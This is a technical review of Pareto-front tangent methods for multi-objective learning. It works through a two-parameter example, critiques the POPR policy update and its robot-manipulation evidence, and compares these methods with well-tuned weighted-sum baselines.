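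For a worked example, take two parameters $x$ and $y$, and let the returns be $J_1=-f_1$ and $J_2=-f_2$ with

$$f_1=\tfrac12(x^2+4y^2),\qquad f_2=\tfrac12\big(4(x-1)^2+(y-1)^2\big).$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the optimum is at about (0.5, 0.059). The gradients there, $g_1=(-0.5,-0.235)$ and $g_2=(2,\ 0.941)$, point in opposite directions along a line with a slope of 0.47. The matrix $H$ is diagonal, with entries 1.6 and 3.4. Shifting weight from the first objective to the second, with $\beta=(-1,\ 1)$, gives the tangent $v=(2.5/1.6,\ 1.176/3.4)$, or about (1.56, 0.35). Its slope is 0.22, less than half that of the gradients.

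Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 means setting $t=0.1$, and the tangent step gives (0.656, 0.093). The true optimum for those weights is (0.632, 0.097). A Newton step that used the curvature for the new weights would reach it exactly, because both losses are quadratic.

The Pareto set in this example is a curve. The table gives the vertical distance from the curve after a step along $g_2$ and after a tangent step of the same length.

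| Step length | Miss after a gradient step | Miss after a tangent step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.023 |

The tangent step is about ten times more accurate at the shortest length, but this advantage nearly disappears at the longest because the curve bends away from its tangent.

This is why front-following methods add a corrector. *Efficient first-order predictor-corrector multiple objective optimization for fair misinformation detection* (2022) describes the usual pattern, in which a predictor step moves along the tangent and a corrector then returns the point to the front. Any multi-objective method, including MGDA, can serve as the corrector. According to *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024), the pattern makes sense when the losses are twice continuously differentiable and some regularity conditions hold, because the stationary points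 and their weights then form a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the number of objectives.

### Why gradients are not enough

Roy, So and Ma (2023), in *Optimization on Pareto sets*, prove the tangent formula for any number of strongly convex losses. They also show that an algorithm can't determine the direction of the Pareto set at a point from the gradients alone. Suppose we swap the curvatures of $x$ and $y$ in each loss in the example above, but keep the point and both gradients the same. The diagonal of $H$ becomes 3.4 and 1.6, and the slope of the tangent rises from 0.22 to exactly 1.

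Curvature also determines how much return is lost by moving in a poor direction. A step of size $s$ along $d$ lowers the weighted return by about $\tfrac12s^2\,d^\top Hd$. Among all directions that produce the same first-order shift between two objectives, the tangent loses the least. In the example, following the gradient to get that shift loses only 9% more. But if $H$ had diagonal entries of 1 and 100, and the difference between the gradients was equally large in both coordinates, the gradient step would lose about 25 times as much as the tangent step. Neural networks often have curvatures that differ this widely between directions.

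### Continuous Pareto Exploration

The obstacle to using the tangent in a neural network is the size of $H$. A network with 11 million parameters has a Hessian with more than 100 trillion entries. In 2020, Ma and colleagues found a way to avoid building it. Their method, Continuous Pareto Exploration, has six steps:

1. Train a network with any gradient method, such as a weighted sum or MGDA, until it is roughly Pareto-stationary.
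2. Find the balancing weights $\alpha$ by solving MGDA's shortest-mixture problem.
3. Correct for imperfect stationarity. The shortest mixture $c=\sum_i\alpha_i g_i$ is usually not quite zero, so subtract it from every gradient.
4. Pick a random vector $\beta$ and solve $Hv=\sum_i\beta_i(g_i-c)$ approximately for $v$.
5. Scale $v$ to length 1 and move the parameters by $sv$, where $s$ is a chosen step size.
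6. Train the new network briefly to bring it back to the front. Keep it if no network found so far dominates it, then explore from there.

The correction in step 3 is the smallest common change to the gradients that makes them cancel exactly. For example, the shortest mixture of the gradients (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) is (0, 0.1), and subtracting it from each leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The correction has no effect if the entries of $\beta$ sum to zero, because the copies of $c$ on the right-hand side then cancel, but a random $\beta$ needn't sum to zero. Ma and colleagues found the correction useful on a small test network but got better results without it on their larger digit-recognition task.

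For step 4, they use MINRES, an iterative solver that needs only products of $H$ with a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute $Hu$ by taking the gradient of the inner product between $u$ and the weighted gradient, with $u$ held fixed. This takes about as much computation as a few ordinary gradients, so $k$ iterations on a network with $n$ parameters take $O(kn)$ time. MINRES works on matrices with both positive and negative curvature, and its error in solving the equation never rises from one iteration to the next, so stopping early still gives a usable direction. If the solver starts from zero, its first iteration can only return a multiple of the right-hand side, which is a mixture of gradients. Later iterations turn the direction towards the tangent.

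If $v$ is tangent to the front, so is $-v$, and a random $\beta$ doesn't show which of them leads to unexplored trade-offs. Ma and colleagues use the gradients to predict how each loss would change and discard the unwanted direction. Setting $\beta$ to the desired change in the objectives' weights would avoid this problem. When $H$ has only positive curvature, $\langle\sum_i\beta_i g_i,v\rangle=v^\top Hv$ is positive, so with two objectives, return increases for the objective whose weight increases.

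Random choices are suitable for mapping the whole front, but not for reaching one person's preferred trade-off. Roy and colleagues study a directed search, in which a separate preference function ranks the points of the Pareto set. Their algorithm uses curvature to estimate how the value of this function changes with the weights, then updates the weights to improve it. For smooth, strongly convex losses, they prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point of this problem at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds.

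The 2020 method is "continuous" because it interpolates between networks, treating weighted averages of a network's parameters and those of its offspring as further approximate solutions. With two objectives, the resulting chain lets a user move from one end of the explored front to the other by adjusting a single value.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Ma and colleagues tested the method on five supervised-learning datasets, none of which involved reinforcement learning. Three contained images of two overlapping digits or items of clothing, which a network had to recognise. The fourth contained US census records, from which a network predicted three things about a person, such as whether they were at least 40. The fifth contained photographs of faces, from which a network of about 11 million parameters predicted age, gender and race.

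On MultiMNIST, the two-digit dataset, expanding from a trained network was about 30 times faster than retraining from scratch with new loss weights. A stronger baseline started from the same trained network and ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on reweighted losses with the same computing budget. The tangent method found clearly better solutions than this baseline on four of the five datasets, all but the census data.

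Repeated runs on faces gave less consistent results. The 15 comparisons used different starting networks and pairs of losses. The tangent method nearly dominated every SGD variant in five of them, clearly lost to one variant in another, and was about even with the variants in the remaining nine.

The gain also depended on how much of the front was already known. On MultiMNIST, expansion from a single MGDA solution raised the hypervolume from 7.831 to 7.896, using about a fifth of the compute of the original training. Expansion from a set of solutions trained with different weighted sums raised it only from 8.019 to 8.034, using about a third of the training compute.

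On a synthetic problem with three parameters, the saving came from the correction back to the front, which took 100 gradient evaluations after tangent steps and 1,818 after steps along reweighted gradients. Computing the tangents took 300 Hessian-vector products, so tangent steps saved much more computation in correction than they added in prediction.

Using more solver iterations to get a more accurate tangent didn't always help. On MultiMNIST with a step size of 0.1, hypervolume was 7.731 after 20 iterations, 7.739 after 30, 7.734 after 50 and 7.669 after 500. Ma and colleagues suspect that the 500-iteration direction led to a region where a step of 0.1 was unsuitable. Shorter steps followed the front more closely, as in the worked example. With 50 iterations, hypervolume fell from 7.741 at a step size of 0.05 to 7.712 at 0.5, but the shorter steps needed ten times as many moves to cover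 the same distance. All these differences are below 1%, so the method was not very sensitive to either setting.

The solution for $v$ may not be unique. In a 1,500-parameter network, the researchers found more than 600 independent directions in which $H$ had no curvature. For two objectives, they proved that adding such a direction to a tangent changes neither the slope nor the curvature of the path through loss space. But this result assumes that the tangent equation has a solution. *On the Treatment of Optimization Problems with L1 Penalty Terms* (2020) traced a front for a network with 173 parameters and calls continuation with a singular Hessian an open problem.

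### Estimating curvature for a policy

In supervised learning, the dataset stays the same when the network changes. A policy's data come from its own behaviour, which makes its Hessian harder to estimate. Let $\tau$ be an episode, $R_i(\tau)$ its return on sub-reward $i$, and $z=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Then

$$\nabla^2J_i=\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[R_i(\tau)\,(zz^\top+\nabla_\theta z)\big].$$

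The first term multiplies two sums that each run over the whole episode, so it can be extremely noisy in long tasks.

Differentiating the usual policy-gradient estimate again omits that term. Suppose a task lasts one step and has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. A policy with one parameter picks the first action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so its expected return is $p$. The true second derivative is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, or about 0.094 at $p=0.25$. Differentiating the estimate with the recorded actions and advantages held fixed gives zero on average. PPO's probability ratio restores the term for one-step tasks, but in longer tasks its objective still holds the visited states fixed.

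Solving for $v$ then amplifies the noise. Suppose the true curvature in one direction is 1, but the estimate is 2.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half. The estimates are correct on average, but their inverses average about −4.8, so the mean step has the wrong sign. Adding a constant to the diagonal of $H$ prevents such extreme steps. But a larger constant also brings the direction closer to a plain mixture of gradients, which reduces the benefit of estimating curvature.

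Correction after each move also requires more data collection for a policy. A classifier can return to the front using the same images, but a policy generally needs new episodes. Algorithms that reuse stored experience need fewer new episodes, although the stored data become less representative of the policy's behaviour the further the policy moves.

### Flat, kinked and uneven fronts

A front may not have a usable tangent. In finite tasks without regularisation, the front has the corners and flat edges that Li and colleagues described. Along an edge, $H$ has no curvature in the direction that changes the trade-off, so the tangent equation has no solution for a change in weights.

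The Pareto set can be irregular even when the individual losses are smooth. Roy and colleagues give an example with three quadratic losses in two dimensions where the Pareto set is not smooth. The set of points paired with their balancing weights is smooth, but dropping the weights can make the set cross itself.

A penalty on the policy can remove the corners in finite tasks, as CAPQL's entropy term did. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) analyses a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The problem becomes strongly convex when written in terms of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, though it is generally not convex in the policy's action probabilities. With two objectives and enough exploration, each weight then has a unique optimum, which moves continuously along the front as the weight changes.

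The optimum can still move very unevenly as the weight changes. In the worked example, the returns change by about 16 units per unit of weight at either end of the front but by only 1.4 in the middle. Jiang and colleagues estimate this rate of change from solved points and choose weights whose solutions are equally spaced along the front, rather than weights equally spaced between 0 and 1. In tests on bandits, control tasks and language-model alignment, this covered the front more evenly than their baselines. For tangent methods, it suggests limiting the change in returns rather than the change in weights.

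### Front tracking in reinforcement learning

Recent work on policies follows the front without computing $H$. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces MPFT, a population-free form of Pareto tracking. MPFT first trains one policy for each objective alone, then moves each policy along the front. PA2D-MORL instead evolves a population of policies.

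The movement has two phases. For the track that starts from objective $i$, a "reverse" phase applies MGDA to every objective except $i$. With two objectives, this follows the other objective's gradient. An "ascent" phase then applies MGDA to all objectives, including $i$, to bring the policy back towards the front. Most experiments alternated one reverse episode with two ascent episodes. The two phases resemble a predictor-corrector method, except that the predictor is a gradient step rather than a tangent step.

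After tracking, MPFT finds the largest gap in the front. It trains a new policy from scratch towards that gap, giving more weight to the objectives that are furthest below the best values at the gap's edges, and tracks outwards from there. Finally, it merges all the policies and removes the dominated ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared MPFT with PGMORL, PA2D-MORL and C-MORL, another population-based method, on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. The three earlier methods used PPO. MPFT also ran with TD7, which reuses stored experience. The table gives the average hypervolume and the number of interactions with the environment, in millions. The units of hypervolume differ between rows.

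| Task | Best earlier method | MPFT with PPO | MPFT with TD7 | Interactions, earlier method | Interactions, MPFT with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 2 objectives | 1.31 | 1.37 | 2.04 | 41.9 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 objectives | 3.09 | 3.10 | 3.51 | 41.9 | 13.5 |
| Hopper, 2 objectives | 3.18 | 3.37 | 3.68 | 85.2 | 27.0 |
| Ant, 2 objectives | 0.94 | 0.43 | 7.04 | 85.2 | 24.6 |
| Swimmer, 2 objectives | 3.52 | 3.49 | 3.54 | 21.0 | 5.5 |
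| Hopper, 3 objectives | 7.62 | 7.58 | 9.61 | 135.2 | 55.7 |

With TD7, MPFT had the largest hypervolume on every task and used 78% fewer interactions on average than the earlier methods. With PPO, which gives a fairer test of tracking itself, MPFT roughly matched the best earlier method on five tasks and did worse on Ant, using 66% fewer interactions on average. Most of the improvement in hypervolume therefore came from TD7. The gap is widest on Ant, where the researchers scaled down the speed reward so that standing still became a local optimum that was easy to get stuck in.

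MPFT used substantially fewer interactions than the earlier methods, but the exact difference is uncertain. Each earlier method was given a fixed number of interactions, large enough for it to converge, and the comparison doesn't show how soon each one reached the hypervolume that MPFT achieved.

Most of MPFT's hypervolume came from tracking. On Walker2d with TD7, the hypervolume was 1.95 without gap-filling, 2.04 after filling one gap and 2.20 after filling six. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, a single track without gap-filling reached 8.22 with about a quarter of the interactions C-MORL used to reach 7.93.

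The reverse phase helped on Ant, but on HalfCheetah and Swimmer the best setting had no reverse episodes. Exact MGDA can't leave a Pareto-stationary point, so any movement along the front in those runs must have come from imperfect convergence, noise or other features of the training algorithm. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the reverse phase with a tangent computed from curvature.

They also give a proof that the policy stays close to the Pareto-stationary set. The proof assumes positive curvature along the MGDA direction, with a lower bound $h$ between 0 and 1, and requires the share of reverse updates to be below $h/(1+h)$. One reverse episode for every two ascent episodes therefore requires $h$ above 0.5. They acknowledge that flat regions and saddle points can violate the curvature assumption.

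According to the proof, the remaining error shrinks to zero with a smoothing constant $\mu$ and the length of each reverse-and-ascent cycle. But the bound on the effect of the reverse updates includes a factor of $\mu$ in a term that shouldn't have one. Without that factor, the proof guarantees only that the policy stays within a bounded distance of the stationary set, and that bound grows with the share of reverse updates.

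## The POPR update and its evidence

MPFT maps a whole Pareto front, whereas POPR moves a single policy to the trade-off that one person wants. Liu and colleagues do this by adding a tangent direction to an ordinary policy update. Their paper is a three-page student abstract, and the details of the tangent and the experimental settings are in an online appendix.

### The training loop

1. A language model writes the sub-rewards as code.
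2. A standard algorithm such as PPO or SAC trains a policy on them with equal weights.
3. The system fits the weight vector $\omega$ to people's comparisons.
4. POPR updates the policy for the new weights.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat as people add comparisons or change their minds.

Step 4 uses a composite gradient,

$$g_{\text{total}}=\nabla_\theta L_\omega(\theta)-\lambda\,v(\theta).$$

Here $L_\omega$ is the loss that PPO or SAC minimises for the current weighted reward. The vector $v$ is the output of ParetoExplore, a routine based on Continuous Pareto Exploration, and $\lambda\ge0$ sets its strength. The paper writes the loss as $J_\pi$, which is easy to mistake for a return. Gradient descent subtracts $g_{\text{total}}$, so with $L_\omega=-J_\omega$ the update is

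$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{total}}=\theta+\eta\big(\nabla_\theta J_\omega(\theta)+\lambda\,v(\theta)\big).$$

The two minus signs in front of $v$ cancel, and the policy moves up the weighted return and along $v$ at the same time.

The update is ordinary PPO or SAC when $\lambda=0$, but when $\lambda$ is very large the policy moves along $v$ and hardly responds to the reward. Between these extremes, the update also depends on the length of $v$, which Ma and colleagues scale to 1. If POPR does the same, the tangent term stays at full strength near the target while the policy gradient shrinks to zero.

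In the earlier two-parameter example with target weights of 0.7 and 0.3, if the tangent keeps pointing towards the second objective and $\lambda=0.1$, the two terms balance near (0.68, 0.11) instead of at the target, (0.63, 0.10). The balance point is roughly the best point for weights of 0.65 and 0.35, so the regulariser has changed the trade-off the person asked for. Shrinking $\lambda$ to zero during training would remove this bias.

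### The argument for stability

Liu and colleagues argue that plain retraining after the weights change can push the policy off the Pareto front and make convergence unstable. The tangent term is meant to keep the policy near the front while the gradient moves it towards the new target. They also say this takes less computation than repeated retraining, but they report no timings in the main text.

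In the worked example, plain retraining leaves the Pareto front. When the weights change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, the gradient is steeper than the Pareto set, so a gradient step moves off the set.

But a policy can leave the front without becoming unstable. If the steps are small and the gradients exact, the weighted return rises all the way to the new target. Halfway there, the policy is about 0.009 above the Pareto set, which loses less than 1% of the return gained by the whole move. The target is the same with or without a tangent in the update, because the optimum for positive weights is Pareto-optimal either way. The tangent can therefore improve only the route, the speed, or the choice between local optima.

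The route can still matter, because the detour is longer if curvature differs much more between directions, and a robot that keeps working while it learns has to act on every policy along the way. The argument is weaker for the other causes of instability. A tangent doesn't reduce noise in the advantages or stop the target from switching between two corners of the front, and a badly estimated tangent adds more noise.

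Local updates also can't reach every target. Zhao and colleagues note that a single track can't cross between disconnected parts of a front, so MPFT starts tracks from several policies. POPR follows the tangent from only one policy, so it won't reach the best policy for the new weights if that policy is on another part of the front.

### Does the tangent protect every sub-reward?

At the Pareto front, no return with a positive balancing weight can rise to first order unless another falls. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' description of the tangent as a "safe" update path that avoids worse performance on any sub-objective. In the worked example, moving along the tangent lowers the first return by 0.54 per unit of distance and raises the second by 2.16.

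Such protection would also be of little use to someone who wants a different trade-off. The defensible claim is that moving along the tangent wastes less return than moving in other directions that shift the trade-off by the same amount.

### What adding a vector leaves in place

To keep the policy on the front, an update has to remove the part of the gradient that points away from the front. Adding a tangent vector doesn't remove that part. The table shows the first update in the worked example split into a part along the Pareto set and a part perpendicular to it, using a tangent of length 1.

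| Update | Along the set | Off the set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only, $\lambda=0$ | 0.270 | 0.061 |
| Gradient plus tangent, $\lambda=0.25$ | 0.520 | 0.061 |
| Gradient plus tangent, $\lambda=1$ | 1.270 | 0.061 |
| Gradient plus reversed tangent, $\lambda=0.25$ | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| Gradient projected onto the tangent | 0.270 | 0 |

The drift is 0.061 for every value of $\lambda$. As a share of the movement along the set, it falls from 23% to 5% at $\lambda=1$, which is a partial benefit. But the update is then 4.6 times as long, so it can overshoot the target, and the set bends away from its tangent over long steps.

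The main text on POPR does not describe a separate correction step like the one Ma and colleagues use after every tangent move. The policy gradient has to both return the policy to the front and move it to a new trade-off.

### Which tangent?

A reversed tangent cancels most of the useful movement and leaves the drift, as the fourth row of the table shows. The main text doesn't specify how POPR chooses between $v$ and $-v$.

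It doesn't specify $\beta$ either, the vector that determines which tangent the equation gives. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues drew $\beta$ from a standard normal distribution, which is as likely to give $v$ as $-v$, so the tangent averages to zero. If POPR used this method unchanged, its update would be the ordinary policy gradient plus random movement along the front. For their census data, they flipped a coin for each objective and added up the gradients of those that came up heads. That is a reasonable way to explore, but it ignores a person's weights.

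The natural choice for POPR is $\beta=\omega-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ holds the balancing weights at the current policy. On the front, and without rescaling $v$, the update direction becomes

$$\nabla J_\omega+\lambda H^{-1}\nabla J_\omega=(I+\lambda H^{-1})\,\nabla J_\omega.$$

The curvature correction speeds up movement in flat directions. Because it vanishes at the target, it avoids the bias described above. The separate sub-rewards affect the correction only through the weights $\alpha$ used in $H$, so any benefit would come mainly from second-order optimisation, which doesn't require separate sub-rewards.

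Even with this choice, $v$ can have the wrong sign. Ma and colleagues write the tangent equation for losses, so substituting the person's weights gives $v=H^{-1}\nabla L_\omega$, which points towards a higher loss. With POPR's minus sign, the update direction would be $(I-\lambda H^{-1})\nabla J_\omega$. The tangent would oppose the gradient, and the update would reverse in any direction where $\lambda$ exceeded the curvature. A simple safeguard is to flip the sign of $v$ whenever its inner product with $\nabla J_\omega$ is negative.

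The tangent equation also assumes a Pareto-stationary policy, but the policy generally stops being stationary once it starts moving after the weights change. Ma and colleagues have a correction for approximate stationarity, but POPR's main text doesn't mention it or specify whether the tangent is computed once per change of weights or at every update. Most of the earlier experiments used 50 solver iterations per tangent, each requiring a Hessian-vector product, so repeating this at every policy update would require a lot of computation.

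The learning algorithm can distort the tangent further. Many PPO and SAC implementations use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by nearly the same amount, which would turn a tangent with a slope of 0.22 into one with a slope of 1. PPO's clipping also doesn't cover the added vector $\lambda v$, which can still push the probability ratios further out of range late in a round, when clipping has removed most of the policy gradient.

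### Ways to hold a policy to the front

Projection is the most direct remedy. In *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, Ye and Liu (2021) describe projecting the gradient of a preference function onto the tangent space of the Pareto set, but they consider this too computationally demanding for deep networks. They also identify the tangent space with the directions in which the weighted loss has no curvature. This fails in the worked example, where $H$ has positive curvature in every direction but the Pareto set is still a curve. Projecting onto their space would stop the policy from moving, so an implementation should project onto the solutions of the tangent equation instead.

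Their own algorithm needs only gradients. Written for returns, with $J_\omega$ as the preference function, it chooses the update $d$ by solving

$$\min_d\ \tfrac12\|d-\nabla J_\omega\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle g_i,d\rangle\ge\phi\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The required gain $\phi$ is proportional to the squared length of MGDA's shortest mixture of gradients. When that squared length falls below a tolerance, the algorithm drops the constraint and follows the preference alone. Ye and Liu prove, for infinitely small steps, that every objective improves until the parameters reach the tolerance region. This guarantee is close to the protection that the POPR paper attributes to the tangent, but it holds only away from the front.

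Other methods penalise parameters for being off the Pareto front. In *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025), an inner loop adjusts an auxiliary point to estimate the penalty at the current parameters. An outer step then updates the parameters using the gradients of both the preference function and the penalty. *ParetoM³* (Tang and Lu, 2026) uses a penalty that is zero at every weakly Pareto-optimal point, and its algorithm runs in a single loop. Tang and Lu prove that if the penalty is strong enough and the functions satisfy a local condition on their shape, the algorithm finds an approximately stationary solution that is also close to weakly Pareto-optimal.

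Minimising such a penalty moves the parameters back towards the Pareto set, so a stronger penalty keeps them closer to it. In POPR, a larger $\lambda$ only moves the policy further along the tangent, so "regularisation" is a slightly misleading name for the method.

These alternatives solve a harder problem than POPR does, because the best point for a general preference function may not be on the Pareto front. The best policy for a positively weighted return is already on the front, so a constraint would mainly affect the path to that policy.

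### Results on four tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the whole framework on four simulated manipulation tasks. Two came from Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and two from ManiSkill2, which has a wider range of objects and robots. They measured the success rate during training, with five runs per task, and compared the framework with an expert-written reward, *Text2Reward*, and the Self-Alignment method of Zeng and colleagues.

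| Task | What the robot does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Door Unlock | turns a lock anticlockwise | close to the expert reward's final success rate; faster and steadier than *Text2Reward* |
| Window Open | slides a window open by its handle | the same |
| Open Cabinet Door | drives up to a cabinet and opens its door | better than the expert reward; steadier than Self-Alignment |
| Pick YCB | picks up an everyday object | steadier than Self-Alignment; no specific claim to beat the expert reward |

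Liu and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method outperforms expert-designed rewards "across most tasks", but the body of the paper supports less than that. They explicitly report beating the expert reward only on Open Cabinet Door, and nearly matching it on the two Meta-World tasks. They also say that the method's final performance on ManiSkill2 is higher than that of the baselines, which could include the expert reward on Pick YCB. Even if they do mean to include it, the method beats the expert reward on only two of the four tasks.

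The text describes learning curves but does not give final success rates or the spread between runs. Nearly matching an expert reward would still be a useful result for rewards that no expert had to write. But it is evidence for the framework as a whole, of which the tangent is only one part.

### Other explanations for the gains

Liu and colleagues attribute the speed and stability on Meta-World to both the weight fitting and POPR, but the comparison does not separate their effects. The main text includes no run with the same sub-rewards and weights but with $\lambda=0$.

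The reward code could explain the result on Open Cabinet Door. In *Text2Reward*, policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also learned this task faster with a generated reward than with the expert one. The generated code omitted the expert reward's last stage, in which the robot must steady the door, and this made the task easier to learn. A framework that also uses generated rewards might gain the same advantage.

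Zeng and colleagues provide an even clearer example on Push Chair, another ManiSkill2 task, where their updated reward reached a success rate of about 84% and the expert reward peaked at 35%. Beating an expert reward therefore doesn't require a Pareto method.

Changing the weights during training can also help by acting as a curriculum. On a cube-picking task, Self-Alignment put the most weight first on approaching the cube, then on grasping it, then on carrying it to the goal. Zeng and colleagues observed that training on the final reward from the start might not produce as good a policy as training through the sequence. POPR's loop also changes the weights, so it could benefit in the same way even with $\lambda=0$.

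The methods may also have received different information. Self-Alignment gets its rankings from a language model, whereas Liu and colleagues describe fitting weights to human preferences. Their main text doesn't report how many comparisons they collected or whether people answered them in the experiments. If people did, those answers alone could account for some of the difference.

In its original experiments, the Self-Alignment baseline came close to the expert reward on Open Cabinet Door, with a final success rate of 0.99 over five seeds. Liu and colleagues, however, describe its progress on ManiSkill2 as slow and noisy, with frequent plateaus. A shorter training budget, a different language model or different settings could explain the difference, but the main text doesn't say which, if any, applied.

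It isn't clear how strongly the sub-rewards conflicted, either. Manipulation rewards often describe successive stages, such as reaching a handle, gripping it and pulling. A policy that opens the door well can score highly on all of them, so there is little trade-off between them.

Reward terms can conflict, though. When Zeng and colleagues gave reaching a high weight and pulling a low one, the robot learned to keep touching the handle without opening the door, because clumsy pulling broke contact. They fixed this by raising the weight on pulling, which improved the reward itself. A tangent to the old reward's Pareto front would not have provided that improvement.

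### An experiment that would isolate the tangent

A fair test would start every version from the same equal-weight policies, use the same reward code, and replay one recorded sequence of weights. If each version collected its own comparisons, the weights would soon differ, and their effect would mix with the tangent's. The main comparison would be between $\lambda=0$ and POPR's chosen $\lambda$, with the same learning algorithm and number of interactions.

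If POPR won, two more versions would help to explain why:

- **A longer gradient step.** Adding a tangent lengthens the update. A version that stretches the ordinary gradient to the same length would show whether the larger step is responsible.
- **A random vector of the same length.** This would show whether any extra movement helps, for example by making the policy explore. Ma and colleagues found random directions much worse than tangents in supervised learning, but their networks didn't have to explore.

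The experiment should record every sub-return after each change of weights, along with the length of the shortest mixture of gradients as a rough measure of distance from stationarity. Success rates alone can't show whether the tangent works as intended, because a policy can succeed more often while one of its sub-returns falls, or stay close to the front without succeeding at all. The experiment should also include a large change of weights, where plain retraining is supposed to fail. Counting Hessian-vector products as well as interactions would test the claim about saving computation.

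Open Cabinet Door would be a poor choice of task. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a fixed language-model reward already gave a success rate of 0.97, with a spread of 0.05 between runs. With that spread and five runs per version, a difference must be about 0.07 to be significant at the 5% level, but the success rate can rise by only 0.03.

Push Chair leaves more room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues tested each of their two components separately on this task, which is the kind of ablation POPR needs. The success rate was 0.69 with a fixed reward, 0.74 and 0.76 with one component each, and 0.84 with both. The spreads were between 0.10 and 0.16, so even the largest of these gains is not significant at the 5% level with five runs. The experiment would need about 27 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 from the tangent at a spread of 0.13.

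## Comparisons with a well-tuned weighted sum

Setting $\lambda=0$ in POPR gives a fair comparison only if the plain weighted sum is well tuned. In 2022, Kurin and colleagues showed how much tuning can matter. They compared several gradient-combining methods with a plain sum of the losses, using the same training pipeline, and no method consistently beat the sum on three image datasets and two suites of robot tasks.

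### A plain sum on Meta-World

The robot suites contain 10 and 50 Meta-World tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a door. A single network learns all the tasks in a suite, using SAC. Kurin and colleagues made three changes to an existing implementation:

- **Reward normalisation.** The earlier code normalised rewards with a moving average as the data came in, so it could store very different rewards for similar experiences. Results were also very sensitive to the speed of the average. The new version stored raw rewards and divided them by each task's standard deviation when it sampled a batch.
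- **A larger replay buffer.** The store of past experience held 4 million transitions, which made training steadier than 1 or 2 million did.
- **Actor regularisation.** A small penalty on the squared size of the policy network's parameters raised the average success rate, though the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped.

With these changes, the sum performed about as well as the specialised methods on the 10-task suite, where earlier studies had found PCGrad better. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher. A 50-task run took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop, which randomly masks gradient entries whose signs disagree across tasks.

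Kurin and colleagues tuned the methods reasonably evenly, choosing the actor penalty separately for each method on the 10-task suite and reusing those settings on the 50-task suite. They suspect that the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' original PCGrad experiments because those experiments lacked reward normalisation.

The results provide less evidence about stability. The main measure was the best average success rate at any point in training, so a policy that peaked and then collapsed would still score well. A noisy method is also more likely to reach a high peak by chance. A difference that isn't statistically significant over ten runs could still be large enough to matter.

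IMTL, which computes an update that makes the same angle with every task's gradient, crashed from numerical overflow in all of its Meta-World runs. Up to half of its weights were negative, which reversed the gradients of those tasks. MGDA, whose weights can't be negative and must sum to one, trained without crashing.

Random loss weights were also competitive. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, drawing new weights at every step gave a test accuracy of 91.0%, against 90.9% for both PCGrad and the plain sum. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum per pass through the data. Random weights are chosen without regard to gradient conflict, so resolving it evidently wasn't necessary for good results on CelebA.

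### Steady because it stopped early

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods reduce overfitting by acting as regularisers. Part of their argument is that gradient descent on a sum stops only where the gradients add up to zero, while MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, which includes all of those points. With two tasks, PCGrad can also stop wherever the gradients are exactly opposed.

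In the two-parameter example used earlier for tangents, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions at the optimum for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so neither MGDA nor PCGrad moves from that point. The total loss $f_1+f_2$ is 1.07 there, whereas descent on the plain sum would reduce it to 0.80.

Kurin and colleagues found a similar result on CelebA when they removed the other forms of regularisation. Late in training, the summed gradient had the largest norm under MGDA and IMTL, and both methods had a higher training loss than the plain sum. The specialised methods also started overfitting later than the plain sum, but the plain sum matched their accuracy with early stopping.

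Stopping before the weighted optimum can be useful when a model might overfit a fixed training set. A policy trained and tested in the same simulator has less to gain from stopping early, and it loses return by doing so. Its learning curve may look very steady simply because the policy is no longer changing. Evidence that a Pareto method stabilises training therefore has to include the weighted return the policy reaches.

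The argument applies only partly to POPR, whose update keeps the ordinary policy gradient and so doesn't stop at every Pareto-stationary policy. But a tangent term of fixed length can make the update settle short of the target.

### Separate tasks and sub-rewards

The tasks in the Meta-World suites are separate, so a large enough network could in principle perform optimally on each, and conflict comes from sharing parameters. In preference-based training, objectives can conflict within a single task. An arm opening a door can't pull hard and gently at the same moment, so progress and smoothness can still conflict however large the network is.

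Dividing one sub-reward by a constant changes the best compromise between sub-rewards, whereas dividing all the rewards of a separate task by a constant doesn't change the best behaviour on that task. A fair baseline for POPR should therefore use the same fixed scales as POPR.

Computing separate gradients also adds less overhead with a few sub-rewards than with 50 tasks. GCR-PPO, the projection method of Munn and colleagues, increased the time per training iteration by at most 54% on tasks with many reward terms.

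The study by Munn and colleagues is closer to the POPR setting because it trains one behaviour on several reward terms. It also uses ordinary PPO as a strong baseline on the 13 standard tasks. They tuned the entropy bonus separately for each method and task, and left the other settings at their defaults, which earlier work had tuned extensively for PPO.

GCR-PPO had the higher average return on 10 of the 13 tasks. Over ten seeds, five tasks showed a difference that was significant at the 5% level:

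| Task | PPO, mean ± spread | GCR-PPO, mean ± spread |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 276.58 ± 27.25 | 329.79 ± 24.79 |
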